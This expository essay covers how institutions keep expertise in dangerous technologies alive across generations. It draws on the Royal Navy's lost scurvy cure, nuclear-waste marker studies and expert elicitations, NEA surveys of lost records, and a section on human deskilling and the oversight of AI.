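# Institutions for keeping human understanding of critical technology alive across generations

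## What has to be passed on

Some technologies stay dangerous or indispensable for longer than the careers of the people who understand them. Radioactive waste has the longest literature, since engineers, governments and scholars have been discussing how to keep later generations informed about it since the 1970s. Nuclear weapons raise the problem in another form, and artificial intelligence (AI) has added a new one because machines have begun to take over the work through which people used to become experts. In each case, some institution, such as a laboratory, regulator, archive or profession, has to make sure that enough people can still understand the technology and step in when it goes wrong.

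Such a handover can fail even when the paperwork survives and everyone involved believes it succeeded, as happened with the British Royal Navy's cure for scurvy in the nineteenth century.

### Lemons, limes and the Royal Navy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. Fresh fruit and vegetables cure it quickly, and seafarers discovered this more than once. Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953) describes four ships that left England in 1600 to establish the East India Company. On three of them, 105 men died of scurvy. The crew of the fourth drank lemon juice every day, stayed well, and did all the unloading on arrival because the other crews couldn't. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on six pairs of sick sailors. Of the two men who ate oranges and lemons, one was fit for duty within six days and the other was well enough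 to nurse the rest. The Navy didn't adopt a regular issue of lemon juice until 1795, when it began giving sailors an ounce a day after two weeks at sea. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 but only two between 1806 and 1810.

Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Maciej Cegłowski's essay on his blog Idle Words (2010) gives three reasons: the limes grew on British plantations, people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for either fruit, and many believed that acidity prevented scurvy, so the sourer lime looked like an improvement. In the animal tests reported in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), fresh lime juice had about a quarter of the potency of lemon juice, and the preserved lime juice that ships carried was useless. Armston-Sheret (2024), in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*,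 puts more emphasis on storage and boiling, which destroyed much of the vitamin in either juice. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since later tests showed that preserved lemon juice kept a considerable part of its strength.

For some fifteen years little happened to expose the mistake, because steamships had shortened voyages and diets had improved, so few crews went long enough without fresh food to need the juice. Then in 1875 Sir George Nares took two ships, the Alert and the Discovery, towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice aboard, and scurvy struck hard by the end of the first winter. This was baffling because an earlier Arctic ship, the Investigator, had set out in 1850 and gone through two years of great hardship with very little scurvy. An Admiralty commission investigated but, as Chick puts it, reached no satisfactory conclusion. Some forty years later a researcher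 named Smith found the explanation in the Admiralty's own files, which showed that the Investigator had carried lemon juice and Nares had carried lime.

Meanwhile, doctors had built a new theory on the failure. During the Jackson–Harmsworth expedition to the Arctic in the 1890s, a party that ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed healthy, while the men on the ship drank lime juice daily, ate tinned and salted meat, and fell ill. Fresh meat contains vitamin C, but Reginald Koettlitz, the expedition's doctor, concluded that tainted meat caused scurvy through poisons called ptomaines. In 1901 he sailed to the Antarctic as chief physician to Robert Falcon Scott. Armston-Sheret describes how the organisers excluded salt meat, sampled the provisions themselves and asked for a chemist to analyse the rest. Scurvy broke out anyway, and the men recovered on fresh seal meat. Scott provisioned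 his 1910 expedition on the same theory. One of its surgeons lectured the men that scurvy was an acid poisoning of the blood by bacteria, more than a century after the Navy had nearly eliminated the disease.

The Navy had a practice that worked but had never understood why, although popular accounts describe the episode as the loss of a cure. Lind himself believed that damp air blocked the pores of the skin and that citrus cleared them. He later treated patients with lemon juice that he had concentrated by heating, which destroyed much of the vitamin, and he never compared it with fresh fruit. Varga (2023), in *Understanding in Medicine*, uses the episode to distinguish understanding a disease from knowing what relieves it. A surgeon can cure scurvy knowing only that lemons work, but he needs to know the mechanism to predict what will happen if someone boils the juice, changes the fruit or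 feeds the crew on bear meat.

A theory can also do harm. In 1734 the physician Johann Bachstrom stated that a want of fresh vegetable food was the only cause of scurvy. He was far nearer the truth than Lind, whose richer explanation was wrong, and *Causal (mis)understanding and the search for scientific explanations* (De Vreese, 2008) concludes that a search for mechanisms can mislead as easily as it enlightens. Lime was recommended because of a false theory that acidity was what worked against scurvy. The Navy's success never settled the matter among physicians, and *Scurvy on sea and land* (Harrison) finds that they went on counting fatigue, weather and low spirits among the causes. In 1900 *The Lime-Juice Ration*, published in the medical press, described the old view as "an article of medical faith". People who inherit a practice without a sound explanation cannot tell a harmless change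 from a fatal one, and if conditions are easy they get no warning.

### Records, knowledge and memory

The most careful vocabulary for this kind of loss comes from work on radioactive waste. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an international programme on the subject from 2011 to 2018, and its *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) includes a glossary. A record is information that somebody has selected, fixed on a medium and kept for later use, with enough context to make sense of it. Knowledge is the ability, gained through learning, to understand, interpret and use records. Memory is awareness of past events, people and places, and of what people in the past knew. For a hazard, this means a society's awareness that it exists and why it matters.

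A society can lose any one of these and keep the others. At the time of the Nares inquiry, the Admiralty's files were intact and everybody remembered that juice had beaten scurvy. But people could no longer read the old reports correctly, because the Navy's surgeons of 1800 had used "lime juice" to mean lemon juice.

During the First World War, Chick relates, well-meaning authorities urged the British public to send dried vegetables to prisoners of war, unaware that dried plants had already been tried against scurvy. An army surgeon named Kramer had reported in the 1730s that thousands of soldiers died in Hungary after he was sent dried herbs from Vienna to treat the disease, and Lind's treatise had kept the story in print. Norwegian researchers had also shown in guinea pigs that drying vegetables destroys most of their protective power.

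Knowledge can also survive in memory without records. In the winter of 1535–36, in what is now Canada, scurvy spread to all but a handful of the explorer Jacques Cartier's 110 men. They recovered with a brew of leaves that the local people taught them to make. The local people knew the recipe from using it and had no written record of it. European writers later had to guess which tree the leaves came from, and some supposed it was spruce. A craft that people still practice would be in much the same position if a fire destroyed its records.

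The agency insists that books and files are not themselves knowledge. Keeping records preserves the chance of regaining knowledge by study, as scholars did with the Rosetta Stone and Smith did with the Admiralty's papers. To preserve the knowledge itself, people have to keep learning, which an institution can support by paying for a university chair or helping one generation pass its skills to the next. This view rests on an older distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can set down in words, drawings or code, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. Examples of tacit knowledge are a cook's sense of when a sauce is about to turn and an engineer's sense that a reading looks wrong. People pass it on by working together. Some scholars have even argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if the people with the tacit knowledge died without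 successors. Tacit knowledge is not always sound, however. Scott's medical staff inspected each newly opened tin for spoilage, but however practised they became, the skill did nothing against scurvy.

The distinction affects the choice of route. In mediated transmission, each generation passes the message to the next. It can translate the language and restore the context, but it can also garble the content, as the Navy did. Direct transmission, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls non-mediated, sends the message in its original form to a reader in the distant future without relying on anyone in between. This is usually done with a marker, a durable object placed at the site to tell later people what lies there. A marker can carry a warning but not tacit knowledge, which needs a teacher and a pupil alive at the same time. Tacit knowledge therefore needs custodians, who are people or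 bodies with the duty to keep the knowledge of a hazard or technology and to train their own successors.

Custodians make oversight possible. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations guide radiation safety worldwide, describes oversight as "watchful care", with society "keeping an eye" on a technical system and on whether people carry out the plans they made for it. Only people can exercise oversight, which the commission contrasts with controls built into the system itself, such as a barrier that keeps groundwater out. The commission concedes that this definition is thin. The people overseeing a machine that can fail must also understand it well enough to notice trouble and be in a position to act, because watching alone protects nobody.

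### A sealed repository and an AI system

A repository is a deep underground facility for the permanent disposal of radioactive waste. Its designers aim for rock and engineered barriers to contain the waste for hundreds of thousands of years without oversight or maintenance, even if people forget the site. The contents hardly change except by slow decay. The agency still wants oversight to last as long as possible. It envisions roughly a century of work up to closure, a few hundred years of indirect oversight, and then a very long period with no oversight. Memory of the site is needed mainly to keep people from drilling into it by accident, and knowledge about it is needed so that a later society can decide for itself whether to open it.

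Almost none of this holds for AI. Developers replace their systems within months, so a thorough account of one model soon describes something few people use. Engineers train these systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and even the makers have never fully understood the results, so there is no complete understanding to archive. In that respect AI is closer to lemon juice in 1795, which worked before anyone knew why, than to a sealed vault. And where safety depends on people noticing errors and intervening, nothing like the vault's rock provides protection once those people are gone. Institutions therefore need to maintain a continuing supply of people who can learn the next system and judge it.

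*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear experience and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies build much of it, and it develops fast and unpredictably. Hatz answers that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings, and that it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This seems right for the transmission of expertise, although that is not one of the four problem areas into which she sorts the literature. The nuclear programmes have long experience of staff turnover, unreadable files and skills that go unpractised, but their central method, leaving a hazard that needs no attendants, does not transfer to AI.

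Three processes threaten the supply of people who can oversee AI.

Deskilling is the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the task. *The generative paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that a store of expertise grows with practice and shrinks with disuse and departures, but there is still no validated measure of it. At Google, AI now generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it, according to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026). The same paper cites work by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided, which is the skill that approving code requires. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how operators can become passive supervisors who can no longer spot an anomaly or challenge the machine's output. Retraining them takes time, and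 *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect the decisions people make before the training has worked.

Supersession happens when AI develops abilities beyond those of any human expert. The term comes from *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities* (2026), which argues that it compounds with deskilling, so that people get worse at tasks they used to do while AI takes on tasks that no person has ever done. Practice can slow deskilling but cannot restore a skill that no one has had. The realistic aim may then be verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker that people normally use. This aim depends largely on checking an answer being easier than finding it, which is often true, but how far it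 holds as the answers get harder is an open question.

Expertise is concentrated when the people who still understand a technology work in very few places. A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge of how to build the most capable AI systems, and much of it is tacit or secret. A regulator or university that wants to check a company's account of its own system needs experts who do not work there, and if one of those companies fails or changes course, part of the world's understanding may be lost. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of a society whose productive capacity lies "in too few private hands", but it offers an argument and no measurements. The nearest data concern science more broadly. An analysis by Hao and colleagues, cited in *The generative paradox*, found that where researchers adopted AI, their individual output rose while teams shrank and included fewer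 junior members. This correlation does not show that anyone lost a skill, but fewer junior members now would still mean fewer people to take over later.

Every remedy costs money. Keeping a person in practice means paying, year after year, for work that a machine could do faster, to guard against a failure that may never happen. Each generation has to agree to keep paying. One attraction of sealed disposal is that it limits this burden on future generations. Technologies that cannot be sealed away require evidence about which arrangements keep people able to understand them and intervene, for how long, and at what cost.

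## Expert panels on warning people 10,000 years from now

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* in *Science*. He supported nuclear power but called it a "Faustian bargain" in which nuclear engineers offered society an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and society in return would need unusual vigilance and institutions that lasted far longer than most do.

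Weinberg thought the vigilance was manageable, since it meant running the technology with able and well-trained people. Longevity worried him more, because plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. He argued that waste is a fairly small problem if intelligent people are always around to deal with whatever nobody foresaw, but no society can promise that. He favoured burial in salt because it would need little attention, though somebody might still have to stop later generations from drilling into it. He cited the military "priesthood" that guarded nuclear weapons against accidental use as a precedent, and he expected civilian nuclear energy to need something similar for even longer. He also hoped the demand for longevity would prove unnecessary.

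He left open how such a priesthood would work and whether a warning could replace it. Over the next two decades, the American government asked panels of experts versions of both questions.

### The atomic priesthood and the relay

The Human Interference Task Force began work in 1981 for the Department of Energy, under the engineering company Bechtel. It looked for ways to make later generations less likely to disturb a repository. Its 1984 final report recommended markers at the site and records kept elsewhere. The group is remembered mainly for one consultant, Thomas Sebeok, who specialized in semiotics, the study of signs. He published an updated version of his contribution as a lecture in *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok, 1982).

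Bechtel had asked him for a reasonably fail-safe way to communicate across 10,000 years. He concluded that none exists, because signs lose their meaning. Modern readers cannot reliably understand Middle English and find Old English incomprehensible. Gestures vary even between neighbours. A circle of thumb and forefinger means "OK" to an American, money in Japan and something worthless in the south of France. Pictures also depend on convention, and he reproduced a drawing of a crowd of people who might be fighting or dancing. Any message should therefore give the same information in words, images and symbols, so that a reader who misses one part can recover it from another.

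Sebeok proposed a legend and an annual ritual to keep people away over the long run. He called this laying a "false trail", since ordinary people would avoid the place out of superstition, without knowing about the radiation. Only an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, experts in radiation sickness, linguists, anthropologists and others would know the truth, and its members would choose their own successors. He admitted that the folklorists he consulted knew of no precedent for deliberately founding such a tradition. The closest parallel they could offer was the curses on Egyptian royal tombs, which had not stopped the robbers.

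His less famous proposal was a relay, a scheduled form of the mediated transmission introduced earlier. Ten thousand years is about 300 generations, and Sebeok recommended writing the message at the site for only the next three, in modern English and familiar pictures. A second message would ask people about 250 years later to rewrite the warning in whatever form worked best by then, and to leave the same request for the people 250 years after them. Archives would hold an accurate scientific account, which each age would update.

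The timetable has a gap, because three generations cover only about a century and the first rewriting would not be due for another 150 years. The chain also has some forty links. If each succeeds or fails independently, each needs a better than 98% chance of success for the whole chain to have even odds. Sebeok conceded that nothing assures that later generations will obey. He gave the priesthood the task of making them obey, through moral authority and perhaps a veiled threat of supernatural punishment.

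Critics attacked the priesthood's secrecy and self-selection. Susan Garfield, an advocate of "nuclear guardianship," argued in 1994 that an atomic priesthood would not be guardianship, because guardianship depends on an informed public and Sebeok would have left the public ignorant. Sebastian Musch's 2016 article in the journal Zygon discussed the idea alongside science fiction about religion and the end of civilization. A body whose standing depends on other people's ignorance has a reason to preserve that ignorance, and outsiders cannot check whether its members still understand what they guard. The false trail would also deliberately leave people with a sound practice and a false explanation for it, as the Royal Navy had in 1860.

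Some critics take the word "priesthood" more seriously than Sebeok did. He called it merely a colourful term for a self-perpetuating committee independent of government. Independence could help the committee outlive the state that founded it, as the Catholic Church, the usual model for such a body, has outlived many states. A committee can also choose its own members without keeping its subject secret, as scientific academies do. The relay does not require a false legend, and it is the sounder part of the plan because it assumes that people will have to keep remaking the warning.

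The German journal Zeitschrift für Semiotik asked a range of writers about the same problem and published their answers in 1984. The best-known answer came from Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri, who suggested breeding cats that change colour near radiation and spreading songs and proverbs that tell people to flee when a cat changes colour. This is another version of the legend and has the same weakness, because the cats might survive after the proverbs had changed their meaning.

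### Four teams imagine the future

The next panels considered a real site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which lies about 2,150 feet down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It was designed for waste from the weapons programme that contains elements heavier than uranium. Federal rules set a period of 10,000 years. Calculations indicated that no waste would escape for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it, so the main danger was that people might drill or dig there without knowing it was there. Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory in Albuquerque, asked experts how likely that was.

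*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the procedure. An outside committee picked sixteen people from fields such as law, physics, history and futures research, and Sandia grouped them by region into four teams of four. They toured the site and practised expressing beliefs as probabilities. Each then had two months to do about two weeks' work. When they returned, a specialist in decision analysis questioned each team. This process, called elicitation, breaks a question that nobody can answer into smaller ones that people are more willing to guess at, such as how likely a certain kind of society is and how likely that society is to drill. Analysts then multiply and add the resulting probabilities.

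The Southwest team, which included an astrophysicist who wrote science fiction, produced the simplest example. It gave the United States a 0.1% chance of keeping political control of the area throughout the period. If control changed, the team gave technology a 47.5% chance of rising steadily, an 8.75% chance of declining steadily and a 43.75% chance of falling and recovering in a "seesaw". On average, its members put the chance of an intrusion at 2% with rising technology, 11.3% with declining technology and 13.8% with the seesaw. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gives an overall 8% chance of an intrusion. Three-quarters of that comes from the seesaw, in which a society forgets about the waste and later relearns how to drill.

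The Washington A team based its future scenarios on the demand for natural resources. Three of its members gave, on average, a 23% chance of intrusion in the first 200 years and 17% in the remaining 9,800. The fourth member disagreed with them about whether anyone would still be guarding the site. If present trends continued, the three expected the chance of effective guarding to halve every 25 years, falling below half a percent after 200 years. He put it at 90% after 200 years, falling to zero after 2,000. His first guess at the overall chance of intrusion was 7%, but his answers to the detailed questions, in which he assumed there were no guards, came to 70%.

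The Boston team estimated how often various activities would happen, then adjusted the rates for what people might remember. If the site survived only as a myth, the team expected 60% as much drilling as if everyone had forgotten it, the same reduction it expected from accurate knowledge. But it expected a myth to attract four times as many archaeological digs as accurate knowledge would, and fifty times as many as if the site were forgotten. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a legend like Sebeok's false trail would make people curious, a drawback he passed over.

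The Washington B team gave the government an 80% chance of controlling the site prudently and effectively for the first 200 years and a 33% chance after that. Like the Boston team, it expected oil and gas drilling to end within a few centuries because the fuel would be gone or unwanted. If control had lapsed, it expected archaeologists or other scientists to try digging once or twice every thousand years, with a 1% to 5% chance that any attempt would reach the waste.

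Hora and colleagues present the results side by side. The table below omits deliberate acts, such as reopening the site to store more waste, and activities that they did not expect to release waste, such as building dams.

| Team | Type of intrusion | Chance of at least one in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Oil and gas drilling | 3.7% |
| Boston | Archaeology | 3.2% |
| Boston | Wells for injecting industrial waste | 1.1%, 29% and 82% (three members) |
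| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Southwest | Mining | 0.9% |
| Washington A | Resource exploration and extraction | 20.2% |
| Washington A | Machines, tunnelling and similar | 15.8% |
| Washington B | Oil and gas drilling | 1.0% |
| Washington B | Archaeology and other science | 3.0% |
| Washington B | Water wells | Below 0.1% |

The teams divided up the future differently, so their figures cannot be compared directly, and Hora and colleagues declined to combine them. Some disagreement is still clear, even within a single team. When asked whether precise knowledge of the site would survive beyond 3,000 years in a technologically advanced society, the Boston members put the probability at 85%, 20%, 20% and zero. The analysis used the average, 31.25%, although no member had given that estimate.

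The executive summary is less reliable than the chapters behind it. It gives a range of 0.95% to 7% for the Southwest and Washington A teams, but those figures match single branches of their trees. The totals are about 8% and 40%. The summary also gives Washington B's forecast as 0.93 boreholes per square mile. That number appears to come from multiplying by the 80% chance that the government keeps control, but the team expected drilling only if the government did not keep control. With the correct 20%, the team's answers give about 0.23, which agrees with the 1.0% in the table. The mistake quadrupled the forecast, and nobody could have discovered it through observation.

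### Two designs for a marker

Two of the four teams suggested that Sandia consider leaving the site unmarked, since a monument might attract the curious. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) presents the work of a second panel, which was free to recommend the same thing but did not. The panel's thirteen members, who worked in two teams, included anthropologists, linguists, astronomers, materials scientists and an architect. Team B argued that the site had to have a marker because mining and oil production were already going on nearby.

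Both teams built on a scale of messages that one member, the anthropologist David Givens, had published in 1982. The simplest message conveys that people made something here. The next adds that it is dangerous. A fuller one explains what it is, why it is there, when it was buried and by whom, and the most complex contains detailed records, maps and diagrams. Team A added a level before the most complex one and moved the complete official record to archives elsewhere.

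Team A wanted the place to feel threatening. Its "Menacing Earthworks" design has jagged banks of earth radiating from an open square. The team theorised that all people react alike to certain landscapes. Inside the square, curved concrete walls would shelter granite panels carrying warnings in the six languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with space for a later society to add its own. Carved faces would show horror and sickness. Rooms buried in the four corner banks would hold more detail, and their entrances would be wide enough for a person but too narrow for anyone to carry out an intact slab. The team left the centre empty so that nobody would mistake the site for a place of honour.

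Team B distrusted the appeal to shared instinct and designed a plainer site that would draw visitors to the middle to read. Earth banks about 30 feet high would outline the buried waste and contain magnetic and radar-reflecting materials that aircraft or satellites could detect. Inside would be a circle of granite monoliths, some tall enough to stay above drifting sand and others broad enough to be hard to topple. A central granite structure would carry the fullest account, with a periodic table and a star chart for working out the date of burial. The team relied heavily on sequences of pictures, which Team A considered too ambiguous. Team B also insisted on marking only the ground directly above the waste, because people who drilled inside a larger marked area and found nothing would stop believing the rest of the message.

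They agreed on more than this suggests. The summary of the study, Sandia National Laboratories' *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* (1993), lists seven principles:

- The site must have a marker.
- Messages must be truthful and informative.
- The marker system needs several components.
- It should communicate by several means, such as language, pictures and scientific diagrams.
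- Messages should come at several levels of complexity.
- Builders should use materials that are hardly worth recycling.
- Countries should work together to maintain knowledge of where repositories are and what they contain.

The requirement of truthfulness rules out Sebeok's false trail, and waste programmes have since moved further from frightening people towards informing them. The last principle also requires more than the marker, because somebody has to maintain the international knowledge.

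### From survival to deterrence

Trauth and colleagues asked how likely each design was to survive and how likely an intruder would be to interpret it correctly if it did. The answers depended on the period, the purpose of the digging, and whether the society's technology was more advanced than today's, similar, or less advanced. Team B's members agreed on their figures. The "both" columns in the table below show the probability of survival multiplied by the probability of correct interpretation.

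| Years after closure | Technology | Marker survives | Drillers read it correctly | Both | Archaeologists read it correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Higher | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% | 89% |
| 500 | Similar | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% | 89% |
| 500 | Lower | 90% | 80% | 72% | 90% | 81% |
| 2,000 | Higher | 85% | 90% | 77% | 99% | 84% |
| 2,000 | Similar | 80% | 85% | 68% | 95% | 76% |
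| 2,000 | Lower | 70% | 70% | 49% | 85% | 60% |
| 10,000 | Higher | 85% | 99% | 84% | 99% | 84% |
| 10,000 | Similar | 60% | 80% | 48% | 90% | 54% |
| 10,000 | Lower | 40% | 30% | 12% | 45% | 18% |

"Drillers" covers people looking for minerals or water and people sinking wells to dispose of waste. Team B gave the same figures for all of them. Both teams generally expected archaeologists and other scientists to do better than drillers, because scientists would be more likely to consult outside records.

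In a scenario where people prospect for minerals 10,000 years from now with less advanced technology than today's, Team B gave the marker a 40% chance of surviving. If it survived, the prospectors had a 30% chance of interpreting it correctly. The chance of both is 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%. Sandia had also asked for the chance that people who understood the warning would obey it, but the panel never gave one. Team A replied that the rules covered only accidental intrusion, so anyone who understood the message and dug anyway was outside the problem. Team B said that it could not guarantee that any message would deter a human being. The chance of deterrence is therefore at most 12%, and it would be 6% if half of those who understood the warning ignored it.

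The ceiling also depends heavily on the kind of society one expects, and most of the apparent confidence in the marker comes from expecting civilization to keep advancing. For prospectors at 10,000 years, the ceiling is 84% with advanced technology, 48% with technology like today's and 12% with less advanced technology. The Boston team had thought advanced technology 80% likely in the far future and each of the other levels 10% likely. Weighting Team B's figures that way gives 73%, while treating the three levels as equally likely gives 48%.

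Team A's members answered separately, and their answers show disagreement that an agreed figure can hide. For the same low-technology prospectors, the architect Michael Brill gave an 80% chance of survival and a 50% chance of correct reading, or 40% for both. The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan gave 70% and 1%, or 0.7% for both. The two had spent months on the same design. They were fairly close on whether stone and earth would last, where archaeology and materials science offer some evidence, but differed fiftyfold on whether anyone would understand the writing.

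The two teams even disagreed about which societies threaten the marker. Every member of Team A thought that, 10,000 years from now, the marker was at least as likely to survive in a low-technology society as in an advanced one, which would have the machines to remove it. Team B thought it was more than twice as likely to survive in the advanced society. The teams agreed more about the near term. Everyone gave the marker at least an 85% chance of lasting 500 years, and both teams mostly expected people then to understand it.

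Elicitation is still better than leaving such guesses unstated. It makes experts state their assumptions, tests whether their detailed beliefs fit their overall view, and shows which assumptions matter most. In both studies, whether people would keep watch, remember and be able to read mattered far more than the durability of granite. But the figures describe the beliefs of 29 people in the early 1990s. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for centuries, so the experts can't learn from their errors as weather forecasters do every day. Hora and colleagues called predicting the future "folly" and suggested that the written accounts of possible futures might be worth more than the numbers.

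### Tests on real readers

Parts of the problem can be tested by experiment. Both marker teams called for trials of their messages across cultures, and Trauth and colleagues listed the interpretation of pictures and written text among the subjects needing more study before any marker was built. The panel estimated how well people in the far future would understand the messages before testing them on living people. The Department of Energy later drew up plans to test materials and messages, and to build the permanent markers only after the plant closes.

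The largest relevant trial concerned a different danger, powerful radiation sources such as those in hospital and industrial equipment. People who found such sources in scrap had died because they did not recognize the standard three-bladed radiation symbol. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Organization for Standardization introduced a new warning sign, which shows radiating waves, a skull and crossbones and a running figure on a red triangle. The polling firm Gallup tested candidate designs on 1,650 people in eleven countries, and the two organizations chose this one because it conveyed "danger, stay away" to people of varied ages and schooling.

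That supports Team A and Team B in one respect, since pictures can warn people who share no language and have no training, but it doesn't support their figures for 10,000 years. All 1,650 people lived at the same time, in a world of films, packaging and road signs where a skull already suggests death. The task was also easier, because a sign on a machine only has to make someone back away, while a marker has to explain a danger half a mile underground to people with a reason to drill. A fair test of the markers would show the actual messages to drillers and archaeologists from many cultures and record what they decided to do. The results could then be used to start estimating the number that the panel left out. The test would need repeating as readers change, so someone would have to remain responsible for it.

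## Nuclear waste programmes and the knowledge they lost

Waste programmes were losing track of work done within a single career while expert panels were imagining readers 10,000 years away. In 2011 and 2012 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) asked its members and others in the field for examples of such losses. It concentrated on fairly recent cases, which gave the most practical information about the causes and consequences of each loss.

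### What went missing

In Hungary, the operators of a plant that processes and stores radioactive waste had to rebuild parts of it and reassess its safety to extend its licence. They still had the results of earlier investigations, but nobody had noted down the context, so the files barely met the agency's definition of records. Staff could not tell which figures were the original ones, which ones earlier analysts had used, or how those analysts had processed them, so they had to repeat some of the sampling, measurement and calculation.

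At Hanford in Washington State, where the United States made plutonium for its early atomic bombs, workers buried radioactive waste between 1945 and 1975 at a spot that seemed remote. They left it unmarked to avoid drawing attention to it, and plants grew back over the ground. As the site grew, the spot stopped being remote, and people digging for another purpose later came across the waste. Some records of the burial had survived, but they were inadequate.

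Decommissioning, the work of taking an old nuclear plant apart, depends heavily on old information. The NEA asked two of its decommissioning groups what lost information had cost them, and received 11 replies. All 11 described missing records, such as drawings of the plant as built, inventories of radioactive material, and accounts of past incidents that might have left contamination. The replies also included nine examples of lost memory, including what retiring staff took with them, and five of lost knowledge, such as difficulty interpreting old documents. One project spent more than a quarter of its duration reconstructing the minimum information its planners needed to compare ways of dismantling the plant. Its staff had to repeat radiation surveys, which exposed them to doses they would have avoided with better records.

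The agency also commissioned Marcos Buser, a consultant, to study 21 non-nuclear landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. Their owners included governments, local authorities, companies and private individuals. In every case people had forgotten the dumping or lost the details, which led to uncontrolled pollution and an expensive clean-up. Nuclear sites have had similar problems. William Magwood, the NEA's director-general, has cited Maxey Flats, a burial ground for low-level waste in Kentucky. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, he said poor record-keeping and lost knowledge there led to public alarm and huge remediation costs.

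The agency listed causes of knowledge loss from Buser's sites and the earlier survey. Organisations kept poor records or only one copy, let maps and plans go out of date, ran out of money or went bankrupt, and lost staff to retirement and other jobs. Some people destroyed records on purpose, to escape prosecution or make money, or out of shame. Elsewhere, wars and changed borders caused the loss. Failing technology and decaying materials seemed to matter least. A separate Swiss study of contaminated sites found rivalry between officials, companies and experts in every case it examined. It also found that sometimes the information existed but the people who needed it did not have it.

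This knowledge was lost within decades. Pollution from a dump often appears slowly, while politicians and managers are judged on what happens during their time in office. Years may pass before anyone needs information about the dump, and by then the people who could have explained it have gone.

These samples are small and not random. Buser's sites are all places where a loss had come to light, so they cannot show how often information survives, and they leave out any site that is still forgotten. He also had trouble tracing the reasons for the loss in several cases because the subject was sensitive, so the study probably undercounts deliberate destruction. In many cases nobody had ever intended to keep the information, so the samples are good evidence of what neglect does but weak evidence of how well a serious effort would work.

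The finding about decay needs particular care, because good paper lasts for centuries and files lost within 30 years have had no time to rot. Decay could matter much more over longer periods, and it could matter sooner for digital files, which somebody has to keep copying onto new equipment.

### Thirty-five tools

The surveys were part of the agency's 2011 to 2018 initiative, which involved 21 organisations from 14 countries. Its members concluded that no single method would work over all the periods that matter, and assembled a "toolbox" of 35 methods, which they called mechanisms, sorted into nine groups. A country is supposed to choose several different mechanisms and connect them, so that a person who finds one learns about the others.

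| Group | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated record sets and summary files | 2 | Key information file, set of essential records |
| Memory institutions | 3 | Archives, libraries, museums |
| Markers | 5 | Surface monuments, objects buried at depth |
| Time capsules | 3 | Large visible capsules, small buried ones |
| Culture, education and art | 8 | Local history societies, reuse of the site, school and university teaching |
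| Knowledge management | 3 | Tools for retaining what experts know, analysis of which knowledge is at risk |
| Oversight provisions | 3 | Monitoring, control of land use, planned responsibilities |
| International mechanisms | 6 | Treaties, shared inventories, training programmes |
| Regulatory framework | 2 | National rules, inspections to prevent the misuse of nuclear material |

Most of these already existed. The two new ones, in the first row, address the opposite problem from Hungary's. A repository may generate well over 10,000 records, and a later reader who inherits all of them may be unable to find anything.

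The key information file is a summary of about 40 pages for non-specialists. It describes the repository, the waste and the history of the decisions, and lists sources of further information. Town halls, libraries and international agencies would hold copies. The initiative wanted teachers, local residents and communication specialists to help write it, because engineers are poor judges of what other people will understand. By 2019 there were drafts for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, the planned Swedish repository at Forsmark, and the Centre de la Manche, a closed surface site in Normandy.

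The set of essential records is a selection of original documents for specialists, kept permanently in a few archives. It should be enough for a later society to understand how the repository works and predict the results of interfering with it. To choose the documents, the initiative imagined three things that later people might want to do: carry out their own safety assessment, find out why their ancestors put the waste there, or take something out, perhaps the copper in the containers. A document that helps with none of these may be left out. The weakness of this method is that the selectors have to guess what later people will need, and documents they discard cannot be recovered.

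The toolbox offers least on preserving knowledge, which is where this subject needs it most. All three of its knowledge-management mechanisms are designed for the period before a repository closes. The 12 countries whose rules the agency catalogued all required operators to preserve records in some form, but the agency found no rule that required them to preserve knowledge. It suggested that knowledge is hard to legislate for. An inspector can check whether a file is in an archive much more easily than whether anyone could still use it.

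Specialists advising the initiative proposed a method they called mothballing, which they suggested for periods of up to about a century. An organisation reduces its experts' knowledge to the minimum from which others could rebuild the rest, stores that on paper or in other lasting forms, and continues a little regular teaching. NEA's *The Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2013) records a workshop that had asked how to create a reservoir of tacit knowledge that people could later revive on a larger scale. Six years later, the agency still listed the long-term preservation of knowledge among the subjects that needed more work. This gap is tolerable for a sealed repository, but it would be serious for any technology that needs competent people to look after it, including AI.

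### Why the programmes stopped trying to frighten people

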